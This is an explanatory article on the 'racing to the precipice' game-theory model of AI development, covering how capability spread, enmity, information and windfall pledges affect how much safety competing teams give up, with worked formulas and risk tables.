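# Capability, Luck and Safety in the Racing-to-the-Precipice Model of AI Development

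## What is the racing-to-the-precipice model?

The racing-to-the-precipice model is a game theory model of several teams competing to build the first powerful artificial intelligence. Each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions, but the fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that hurts everyone. The model is meant to show which features of the race raise or lower the chance of that disaster.

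Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman presented the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Shulman contributed to the report while he was a research fellow there. The journal *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016.

"Racing to the Precipice" takes from earlier writers the claims that the first true AIs would probably be extremely powerful and that they could be dangerous without careful control. It doesn't argue for either claim. It assumes that there is some chance of disaster, that disaster becomes more likely as a team skimps on precautions, and that finishing first is worth a great deal. It then works out what teams would do.

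Very little of the model is specific to AI, and according to the original paper it also suits other races, especially technological ones with a large advantage for whoever arrives first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised it to states that compete for a dangerous military technology. One of its historical cases is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The model describes this kind of choice, in which a safety check takes time, a rival may be close, and a disaster would cross borders. Economists still refer to the original paper, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it for the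 result that the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety.

### Teams, scores and payoffs

There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain as the speed at which a team could develop the technology, given its talent, money and other resources, if it took no precautions at all. Chance sets each team's capability before the race, independently and evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. (A large µ means that differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by skimping.)

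Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. This measures how much care the team takes, and is also the probability that its AI will be successful if it wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of a successful AI and a 30% chance of a disaster. A winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which is a harsh but simple assumption.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s, so more safety slows a team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Scores can be negative, since only their order matters. The chance of a disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

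What a team wants comes down to three numbers:

- 1 if it wins and its AI causes no disaster;
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI causes no disaster;
- 0 if a disaster happens, whoever caused it.

Enmity, written e, runs from 0, where a team does not mind who builds the AI so long as it is safe, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues give the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster and so is still worth 0.6 to the loser. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity can exceed 1, for teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, but they leave this case out. They also assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other.

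Emery-Xu and colleagues describe enmity as the opportunity cost of losing, so two firms on friendly terms can have high enmity if the winner takes the whole market. Bova and colleagues use this idea to study a "windfall clause", a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. In their version, the clause works by lowering enmity, because the loser has less to lose when the winner gives much of the prize away. If the firms pledge half the prize, and value the donations as much as their own profits, effective enmity halves.

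The disaster does not have to be the end of the world. Bova and colleagues point out that the payoffs only require it to wipe out the value of the prize for all teams equally, as might happen if an accident led to a complete ban on the technology.

### Two teams, with numbers

In a made-up example, teams A and B have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. If both take full precautions, A scores −0.1 and B scores −0.4, so A wins. There is no disaster, and A's payoff is 1 while B's is 0.5.

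B can do better by cutting its safety level to 0.6, which raises its score to 0 and puts it ahead of A. This creates a 40% chance of disaster, but B's expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A's expected utility falls from 1 to 0.3, so A cuts its own safety level to 0.8 and retakes the lead. B can then cut its safety level further, and so on.

| Situation | A's safety level | B's safety level | A's score | B's score | Winner | Risk of disaster | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
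|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | A | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| B skimps | 1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | B | 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A answers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | A | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The undercutting stops | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A, on a tie | 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

It stops when A's safety level has come down to 0.6. To overtake from there, B would need a safety level below 0.3, and a victory with less than a 30% chance of success is worth less than 0.3. B already gets that much by letting A win (half of 0.6). So B stays behind. A cannot go back up either, because B is close enough that any extra caution would hand over the race. (The tie has to go to A here, in line with the authors' statement that the most capable team always wins.)

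The same team wins in the first and last rows. The only effect of racing is to raise the risk of disaster from zero to 40%, which leaves both teams worse off.

How far the teams cut safety depends on their enmity. With an enmity of 1, B gets nothing from A's success, so it keeps undercutting A until it has no precautions left, and A ends with a safety level of 0.3. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, B never starts undercutting, because A's safe victory is worth at least 0.7 to B. B could overtake a fully safe A only with a safety level below 0.7, which would give B an expected payoff below 0.7.

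### Nash equilibrium

The last row of the table is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams end up at a Nash equilibrium. They think this could happen in practice through what they call a ratchet effect, as in the example, where each team repeatedly cuts its safety a little because the others have.

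This equilibrium is not good for anybody. The abstract of the 2013 report says that in equilibrium each team takes "the correct amount of safety precautions", which here means correct for one team, given what the others are doing. A and B would both prefer the first row, but they cannot stay there, because B gains by leaving as long as A does not react, and neither can hold the other to an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams with enough trust between them might agree to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous, but the model does not allow such agreements.

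### What the teams know

A and B knew each other's capabilities, but teams in a real race may not. "Racing to the Precipice" solves the model under three assumptions about what the teams know.

With **no information**, a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own. It knows only how many rivals it has, how strong enmity is and the range of possible capabilities. Since every team is in the same position, they all choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning.

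With **private information**, a team knows its own capability but not its rivals', so its choice of safety level can depend on its own capability. The result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each team's choice is the best on average over the capabilities its rivals might have. The Manhattan Project looks more like this than like the other two cases. American officials knew their own progress fairly well but Germany's poorly, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this uncertainty partly explains why development took priority over safety.

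With **public information**, as in the example above, all the teams know each other's capability, and what matters is the gap between the top two.

In the no-information case, a team does not know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people had a clear idea of their resources and knowledge but did not know how hard AI was or which routes were likely to lead there. Emery-Xu and colleagues are less convinced. They treat the case as a lower bound on what states know, since a state will usually have at least some understanding of how to build a new technology. Both could be right about different periods, because the case fits a field with no proven method much better than one where everybody is scaling up the same method.

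The paper is best known for its results on these three cases. Its abstract states that the danger increases as teams know more about capabilities, and presents this as an example of an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from knowledge. The body of the paper qualifies this claim. The safest case is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but public information can be safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low.

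### No luck in the race

In the model, chance determines only the teams' capabilities before the race and whether the winner's AI causes a disaster afterward. Once capabilities and safety levels are set, the team with the highest score always wins. For example, if A and B have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and both take full precautions, A wins every time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption because research involves luck even when every team's ability is known, so a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Their version gives the weaker team some chance of winning.

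Capabilities and safety levels determine the winner even in the no-information case, where a team cannot tell whether it will win. Each team's capability is still a definite number, and an observer who knew every team's capability and safety level could name the winner.

*Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his description of capability as a measure of a team's "raw ability and luck". On that reading, luck is part of the capability, c, that a team starts with. In the private and public cases, the team already knows how its luck turned out before it chooses how careful to be. The model does not include luck that occurs during the race.

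### The finding and what it assumes

Armstrong and colleagues find that, in all three information cases, disaster becomes less likely as capability matters more relative to risk-taking in deciding who builds the first AI.

That result comes from a model with no luck and fixed capability. A team that falls behind cannot hire, buy more computing power or copy the leader. It can change only its safety level, so competitive pressure can affect only safety.

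The race is also a single event in which each team chooses a safety level once and the scores then decide the winner. Teams cannot slow down after a worrying test result, and the lead cannot change hands. The ratchet describes how teams might reach the equilibrium, but the equations describe only the equilibrium itself.

Finally, the model assumes that only the winning team can cause a disaster. A careless team that reaches a disastrous AI before anyone else counts as the winner, according to a footnote. But this doesn't cover a careless team in second place whose half-finished system does the damage. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption for that reason, letting both sides affect the risk.

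*Racing to the Precipice* lists possible refinements to its simple model, including fuzzy information about capabilities, different levels of enmity between teams, uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, and a dynamic process instead of a jump straight to the equilibrium. It describes the simple version as enough to provide useful insights.

Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, was more doubtful in comments reproduced in the reading-group notes. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and was useful mainly for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models. He also questioned subtracting safety from capability in the score. If customers reward careful companies, or if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods, then safety may help a team win, and c − s has the wrong sign. Another commenter replied that policy matters most when safety doesn't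 help a team win, so those are the cases to study. That is a fair reason to choose a pessimistic model, but it isn't evidence that the model's results would hold under different assumptions. The abstract of the 2016 journal version, *Racing to the precipice*, includes a sentence that the 2013 abstract lacks: the results point the way to safer development "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

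## Why do teams skimp less when capability counts for more?

When capabilities differ widely, a given cut in safety lets a team overtake fewer rivals but adds just as much danger if it wins, so the team has less reason to make the cut. Armstrong and colleagues work out this trade-off for each of their information cases.

### A small cut in safety

Suppose a team with safety level s considers cutting it by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and this can matter in two ways.

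- The team would have narrowly lost, and now it wins. The rival's victory was worth (1 − e)s to it, if the rival was about as careful, and its own victory is worth s. It gains es.
- The team would have won anyway. Its victory is now slightly more likely to end in disaster, and it loses ε.

Let P be the team's chance of winning, and let R be the extra chance of winning that it gets per unit of safety given up. The expected gain from the cut is then ε × R × es, and the expected loss is ε × P. The team has no reason to move in either direction when these are equal, which happens at

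s = P / (eR).

A team is therefore more careful if it is likely to win anyway, because it has more to lose. It is less careful if enmity is high or if a small cut in safety greatly raises its chance of winning. A safety level cannot exceed 1, so any calculated value above 1 means the team takes full precautions.

Overtaking a rival is worth less as a team's safety level s falls, because a careless team's victory will probably end in disaster. Teams therefore usually stop cutting safety before s reaches zero.

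### No information

With no information, all teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A cut of ε changes the result for a team only if it would have finished second, less than ε behind the winner. The chance of that is ε/µ, however many teams there are. (With more teams the top two are closer together, but any given team is less likely to be one of them, and the two effects cancel.) So P is 1/n, R is 1/µ, and

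s = µ/(en).

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, the model gives a safety level of 0.5. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.005. The cut also lowers the team's payoff by 0.01 in the half of races it would have won anyway, so the expected loss is also 0.005.

If µ doubles to 2, cutting safety by 0.01 adds only half a percentage point to a team's chance of winning, but the expected loss from the cut is the same as before. Both teams therefore raise their safety levels until the gain and the loss are equal again, which happens at full safety.

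As µ approaches 0, by contrast, the teams become almost identical in capability, and the slightest cut in precautions is enough to win. In that limit, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

### Private information

A team that knows its own capability can choose its safety level accordingly. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score, because otherwise it could do better by throwing some of its capability away. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for their version of the race. The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability c wins with probability (c/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all n − 1 rivals are less capable.

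The benefit of cutting safety is harder to calculate, because rivals' safety levels also vary with their capabilities. More capable teams are more careful, so teams' scores are closer together than their capabilities. If safety rises by s′ for each unit of capability, the score rises by only 1 − s′. A team that cuts its safety by ε therefore overtakes any rival that is up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable.

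The chance that the strongest rival falls in this narrow band is its width times (n − 1)cⁿ⁻²/µⁿ⁻¹. When these values go into the formula for s, the powers of µ cancel and leave

e(n − 1)s = c(1 − s′).

The solution is a straight line through zero:

s(c) = c/(en − e + 1).

When two teams have an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.45, and a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2.

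Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that their two-team race has only one symmetric equilibrium in this case, and their formula reduces to this one when luck disappears.

Since µ has dropped out, a team with a capability of 0.9 is equally careful whether µ is 1 or 10. But raising µ makes teams more capable. The model measures capability against the most a team can gain by skimping, so doubling µ doubles a middling team's capability and therefore its safety level, up to the limit of 1.

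The formulas also show why it is dangerous for teams to know their own capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 1, both teams choose a safety level of µ/2 if they have no information. With private information, only a team with the maximum capability, µ, chooses that much safety, and all others choose less. Weak teams know they are weak and cut safety the most. That brings the scores closer together, so a small cut is more likely to put a team ahead of its rival than it would be if everyone were equally careful.

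### Public information

If all capabilities are public, the leader knows it is ahead by a gap of Δ, and a tiny cut in safety usually doesn't change who wins. How much teams skimp then depends on whether the runner-up wants to overtake.

Say that the leader's safety level is s. To get ahead, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ, so its victory would be worth slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay if

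s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. In the earlier example of A and B, the gap was 0.3 and enmity was 0.5, so A's safety level was 0.6. Teams further back have even less reason to overtake than the runner-up, so they don't affect the leader's choice.

As in the private-information case, µ does not appear in the formula. But a larger µ spreads the teams out. The average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1), so the leader usually has more room to be careful when µ is larger.

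### The risk of disaster

The disaster risk is the average of 1 − s over all possible races, where s is the winner's safety level. The formulas have two parts because in some races the winner reaches full safety.

| Information | Winner's safety level, up to 1 | Disaster risk at low µ | Disaster risk at high µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Private | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
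| Public | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give the following risks (calculations made for this reference).

| µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

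The risk falls as µ rises in every column, as Armstrong and colleagues report, but at very different rates. With no information it reaches exactly zero at µ = 2, while with public information it is still 10% at µ = 10.

### Why secrecy helps more at high µ

When µ is large, risk falls as 1/µⁿ under private information but only as 1/µ under public information. In the table, doubling µ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter of its value under private information, but only to a little over half under public information.

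With private information, only weak teams skimp. A weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, and this quickly becomes rare as µ rises. At µ = 4, a team skimps if its capability is below 2. Each of the two teams has a 50% chance of being that weak, so both are in 25% of races. The average risk in those races is one third, which gives the 8% in the table.

With public information, a close runner-up is enough to make even a very strong leader skimp on safety. At µ = 4, the capability gap between the top two teams is below 1 in 44% of races. The average risk in those races is about 52%, which makes the overall risk about 23%.

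The private and public columns are identical up to µ = 1. Armstrong and colleagues say private information is safer when enmity is 1, but their formulas give exactly the same risk in both cases for any µ up to 1 and any number of teams. The reason comes from auctions (calculation made for this reference).

With an enmity of 1, a losing team gets nothing and a winning team gets its safety level, which is its capability minus its score. This is like a sealed-bid auction, where the winner gains the value of the item minus the bid. The score corresponds to the bid and the safety level to the profit.

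A sealed-bid auction and an open one give the winner the same average profit if the bidders' values are independent and come from the same range. The race with private information is like the sealed-bid auction, and the race with public information ends like the open one, where the winner pays just enough to beat the second-highest value. In both races, the winner's average safety level is µ/(n + 1).

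This stops being true when µ exceeds 1, because a team can't be more than fully safe. With public information, some leaders are far enough ahead to be fully safe with some of their lead left over, and that extra lead doesn't make close races safer. With private information, the winner's safety level varies less from race to race, so less is lost to this limit.

### More teams

With either no information or public information, adding teams always makes the race more dangerous, except that a risk of zero can stay at zero. With no information, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by skimping. With public information, more teams usually means a smaller gap between the top two. With an enmity of 1 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 20% with no information and from 23% to 45% with public information (calculations made for this reference).

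The effect of adding teams is more complicated under private information, because two effects work against each other. A team of any given capability skimps more if it has more rivals. But only weak teams skimp, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.

At µ = 4 the first effect is stronger, and the risk rises from 8% with two teams to 33% with five. At µ = 10 the second is stronger, and the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Armstrong and colleagues plot the same reversal for an enmity of 0.5. At that enmity, five teams become safer than two at a µ of about 3.8, when the risk is already down to about 5% (calculation made for this reference). So adding teams only reduces the risk in races that are already fairly safe.

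Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge usually helps. They think splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams forgot each other's capabilities.

However, the formulas compare a race between five random teams with a race between four random teams, so they don't quite describe a merger, which combines two particular teams. The effect of a merger can depend heavily on which teams merge. For example, suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, enmity is 0.5 and everything is public. The leader's safety level is 0.6. If the top two teams merge and keep a capability of 0.9, the gap grows to 0.4 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.8. If the bottom two merge and reach a capability of 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety level drops to 0.2.

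### Less enmity

Armstrong and colleagues think that people can do little about µ, apart from steering research towards methods where skimping on safety gives less of an advantage. Enmity is easier to change, and they suggest reducing it by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, running joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

With no information or public information, the formulas depend only on the ratio µ/e, so halving enmity has the same effect as doubling µ. Either change makes overtaking less attractive, because a team overtakes fewer rivals with a given cut in safety when µ is higher, and gains less from overtaking a rival when enmity is lower.

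With private information, they offset each other only partly. The risks below, calculated for this reference, are for two teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

At µ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 67% to 42% under public information, but only to 56% under private information. At enmity 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.7. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams should share more about their capabilities when µ and enmity are both low, and keep them secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which is one way to lower enmity.

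If a leader shares its technology with the runner-up, enmity may fall, but the gap between them also shrinks. The leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity (Δ/e), so if both halve, safety stays the same.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause lowers enmity even if the firms' feelings about each other don't change. The size of the reduction depends on τ, the share of the prize that the winner donates, and on how much the firms value the donations. Bova and colleagues measure that value with a "donation enmity", w, which runs from 0, where a donation is as good as winning the money, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

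A safe victory is then worth 1 − τw to the winner. The loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from the part that the winner keeps and τ(1 − w) from the donations. The firms behave exactly as if there were no pledge and their enmity were

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

This is lower than e for any pledge, unless w is 1. With public information, the leader's safety level is Δ divided by this new enmity.

Suppose the gap is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.4. The table, calculated for this report with the formulas of Bova and colleagues, shows what happens as the pledge grows.

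| Pledge | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected utility | Runner-up's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader gives away most of the prize and is still better off, because it is far more likely to get a prize at all. Its best option is a pledge of about 71%, the smallest one that makes full safety possible. Any larger pledge gives away more of the prize without making anyone safer. Bova and colleagues show that, in general, if any pledge benefits the leader, its best pledge is the smallest one that guarantees full safety.

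A pledge doesn't always benefit the leader. If the firms dislike the donations enough, with w above 0.5, a small pledge makes the leader worse off and only a large one can help it. If w is above 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety level without a pledge, no pledge helps. A leader that would be fully safe without a pledge gains nothing by signing one, and loses a little unless it values the donations fully.

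The firms could also sign before they know their capabilities. Then they can't choose a pledge to fit the gap, and since the gap could turn out to be tiny, only a pledge of 100% guarantees full safety. Bova and colleagues find that two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 2 would still agree to this if donation enmity were at most about 0.4. With more firms, the race is more dangerous and the limit rises. It is about 0.67 with five firms (calculated for this reference), so they would sign even if they preferred a rival's victory to the donations.

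Firms that sign early might want to leave when they learn who is ahead. Bova and colleagues think this is unlikely, because in most races the firms would rather keep the pledge than have none, although the leader would like to weaken it. Their pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can stay out and benefit from the others' promises. It is less clear who would enforce it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with an enormous windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money.

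Most of this analysis assumes public information. The authors say that the other cases give the same results except where they state otherwise, but the pledge is much less effective with private information when µ is low. For two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1 that value donations as much as their own profits, a 90% pledge reduces the risk from 42% to 5% with public information, but only from 56% to 37% with private information (calculation made for this reference).

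As enmity falls, the firms' scores move closer together. Winning matters less, but overtaking becomes easier, and these effects nearly cancel out. Even when enmity is just above zero, the formula gives a risk of 33%. Only a pledge of exactly 100% removes the conflict, because the firms then have no reason to care who wins and full safety is best for all of them. That is a much stricter requirement than the public case suggests. It matters less when capability counts for more (higher µ), because weak firms rarely win anyway.

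### More than one equilibrium

With public information, the leader's safety level can't be higher than Δ/e, because the runner-up would then overtake. If enmity is below 1, there are many equilibria, and the leader's safety level can be anywhere from Δ to Δ/e, up to the limit of 1 (calculation made for this reference).

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level in equilibrium can range from 0.2 to 0.4. If the leader chooses 0.2 and the runner-up chooses 0, their scores are equal and the leader wins the tie. If the leader becomes more careful, it loses to a team whose AI is certain to cause a disaster. The runner-up can't cut safety any further, and if it becomes more careful, it still loses and gets the same payoff. Neither team can gain by changing its safety level, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true if the leader chooses 0.3 and the runner-up 0.1, or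 if they choose 0.4 and 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues report only the safest of these, and there is good reason to expect it because it is the best one for both teams. The leader's payoff is its own safety level, and the runner-up gets a fixed share of that.

The less safe equilibria also depend on odd behaviour by the runner-up, which takes no precautions in a race it would rather lose. At a safety level of 0, winning would mean certain disaster, while losing is worth 0.1. If the runner-up never set its safety level so low that it would rather lose, it would choose 0.2, which allows the leader to choose 0.4. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach the same pair of safety levels by adding luck to the race and then reducing it towards zero.

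The equilibrium the teams reach may also depend on where they start. If they begin with full precautions and undercut each other in small steps, they stop at the safest equilibrium, because the runner-up gives up there. But if the runner-up is already careless, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger, the leader has to stay ahead of it, and neither has a reason to be the first to take more precautions.

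At the unsafe end of the range, the leader's safety level is Δ, whatever the enmity. The risks are then the public-information risks that the table gives for an enmity of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, for example, the risk could be anywhere between 42% and 67%, depending on which equilibrium the teams reach. Less enmity or a windfall clause would raise the highest safety level the leader could choose, but wouldn't guarantee that it chose that level. A higher µ would raise safety at both ends of the range because it widens Δ.

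## Does the finding compare capability with luck?

The model can't compare skill with luck, because its race contains no luck. Retelling the finding as "teams skimp less when skill matters more than luck" is therefore an easy mistake. Armstrong and colleagues contrast skill with "risk-taking", by which they mean skimping on precautions. This risk is the risk of a disaster, and it has nothing to do with how predictable the race is.

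The most capable team wins every race, whether µ is 0.1 or 10 and whatever the teams know, so µ does not measure skill against luck. If it did, that team would win more often as µ rose.

A model that does compare capability with luck needs a separate parameter for luck. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, has a parameter for technological uncertainty, and even the smallest advantage guarantees victory only as that parameter approaches zero.

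### What µ measures

µ is a ratio. It compares the differences between teams with the most that a team can gain by skimping. Suppose that full precautions take six months, and that the fastest possible team would finish a year before the slowest possible one if neither took any. Then µ is 2. It would rise to 4 if the difference between the teams grew to two years, and also if someone found a way to take the same precautions in three months. Cheaper safety and a more uneven field have the same effect on the race.

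The general level of capability has no effect, because raising every team's capability by 100 raises every score by 100 and leaves the order the same. Teams with capabilities of 100.9 and 100.6 behave exactly like A and B, whose capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6.

Safety levels in the model depend on differences in capability rather than its absolute level. This is obvious with no information or public information, where they depend on the range µ and the gap Δ. It is less obvious with private information, where a team's safety level is proportional to its own capability, c. But that formula assumes that the weakest possible team has a capability of zero. If the weakest possible team has a capability of 100, the c in the formula becomes c − 100 (calculation made for this reference), so a team's safety level depends on how far its capability is above the bottom of the range.

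Equally capable teams are therefore in the most dangerous position. If two teams each have a capability of 100, and both know it, neither takes any precautions, however small their enmity. But if two much weaker teams have capabilities of 0 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes full precautions.

Bova and colleagues interpret µ differently, as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. On their reading, a higher µ means a team probably has to give up a smaller proportion of its score to be safe. That fits the original model, because when the range of capabilities starts at zero, its average and spread rise together.

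The two readings give different predictions if the range of capabilities doesn't start at zero. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities between 10 and 10.5. Full safety would use up only about a tenth of each team's capability, so the average-difficulty reading suggests they would be careful. But the risk of disaster is 75% with no information and 83% in the other two cases, the same as for capabilities between 0 and 0.5.

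The effect of an advance on risk therefore depends on how it helps the teams. A published method that raises every team's capability by the same amount leaves the risk unchanged. One that doubles every team's capability also doubles the gaps between them, which makes the race safer.

### When capability looks like luck

With no information, a team doesn't know whether its capability is high or low, so its capability might as well be luck. For example, two equally talented teams might bet on different research methods, only one of which works. In the model, the team that chose the working method has a higher capability, but most people would say it got lucky.

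In this case, a larger µ makes the race less predictable for the teams, and skimping on safety does less to change the odds. Suppose one of two teams has a safety level 0.1 lower than its rival's. That team is certain to win if µ is 0.1, but its chance of winning falls to 68% if µ is 0.5, 55% if µ is 2 and 51% if µ is 10 (calculation made for this reference).

The popular retelling therefore gets this case backwards. The teams are most careful when the race is most like a lottery to them.

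In an online discussion of the model, one reader attributed the danger of information to a jump in the payoffs. When teams know all the capabilities, a team can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety. Without that knowledge, a tiny cut only slightly improves its chances.

### Effort and luck in tournaments

Economists had studied contests like this long before the race model. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of a promotion to president, when the person's skills have not tripled. They argued that the higher salary is a prize, which makes everyone who hopes to win it work harder.

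In their basic model, two workers compete for two prizes, and the one with the higher output gets the larger prize. Each worker decides how much effort to put into learning skills, and output is the result of that effort plus a random amount. In equilibrium both workers choose the same effort, so the outcome is "purely random", even though each works to win.

The random amount can include more than luck. Lazear and Rosen say it could be an ability that becomes known only slowly over a worker's career. An ability that nobody knows about yet affects behaviour in the same way as luck, and the teams' capabilities in the no-information race are unknown in this way.

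A little more effort changes the result only if the two workers would otherwise have nearly tied. The workers therefore raise their effort until

marginal cost of effort = (difference between the prizes) × (probability density of a tie).

More luck makes close results rarer. If the random amounts follow a normal distribution, doubling their standard deviation halves the density of a tie. It also halves the incentive to work, unless the firm compensates with a bigger difference between the prizes.

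Skimping plays the part of effort in the AI race.

| Tournament | Race with no information |
|---|---|
| Effort | Skimping |
| Luck | Unknown capability |
| Difference between the prizes | es, the gain from winning instead of losing |
| Cost of effort | Extra risk of disaster if the team wins |

More luck reduces effort in the tournament and skimping on safety in the race. An employer would usually be unhappy about the reduced effort, but less skimping makes everyone safer.

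In Lazear and Rosen's model, though, a worker bears the burden of effort even after losing, while in the race a team's own skimping on safety does it no harm if it loses. Lazear and Rosen warn that their equilibrium exists only if chance plays a large enough part. With an even or a normal distribution, the race has an equilibrium however small the spread of capabilities (calculation made for this reference).

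### Other distributions of capability

The density of a tie also gives the teams' safety level when capabilities follow some other distribution than the even one.

Let h be this density for two teams with equal safety levels. In the earlier formula, s = P/(eR), the chance of winning, P, is then 1/2, and the extra chance per unit of safety given up, R, is h. So

s = 1/(2eh).

With an even distribution, h is 1/µ, and the formula gives µ/(2e), as in the original model. Distributions of different shapes are easier to compare in terms of the standard deviation, σ. The safety level is about 1.73σ/e for an even distribution and about 1.77σ/e for a normal one, up to the limit of 1 (calculated for this reference), so the choice between the two hardly matters.

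Other distribution shapes make a bigger difference. An exponential distribution, in which most teams are weak and a few are very strong, gives a safety level of only σ/e. The weak teams have similar capabilities, so close races are more common than one would expect from the standard deviation.

Capabilities can also fall into two groups. Suppose half the teams have had a crucial idea, but nobody knows which ones. Those with the idea have capabilities between 10 and 10.6, and the others have capabilities between 0 and 0.6. The standard deviation is about 5, which would be more than enough for full safety if capabilities were normally distributed. But half the time both teams are in the same group, where a small cut in safety can decide the race. With an enmity of 1, the teams choose a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40% (calculation made for this reference).

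### More than two teams

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, studied what "more luck" must mean for it to reduce contestants' effort. They used Lazear and Rosen's tournament with any number of identical players. They proved that a change in the distribution of luck lowers effort for every number of players and every set of prizes only if it spreads luck out so that no two percentiles are closer together than before and some are further apart.

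Raising µ passes this test because it stretches the whole distribution. A higher standard deviation alone isn't enough to pass. Drugov and Ryvkin compare two distributions over the same range, one with a peak in the middle and the other shaped like a V, with most of the probability near the two ends. The V has the higher standard deviation. With two or three players, effort is the same under both distributions, but with four or more, players work harder under the V.

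The same happens in the race. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the safety levels when capabilities lie between 0 and 2, enmity is 1 and teams have no information.

| Distribution | Standard deviation | Safety level, two teams | Safety level, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in the middle | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Even | 0.58 | 1 | 0.40 |
| V-shaped | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

With five teams, the V-shaped distribution has the highest standard deviation and leads to the least safety. The winner of a large race usually comes from the top of the capability range, and this distribution puts many teams there, so close finishes are common.

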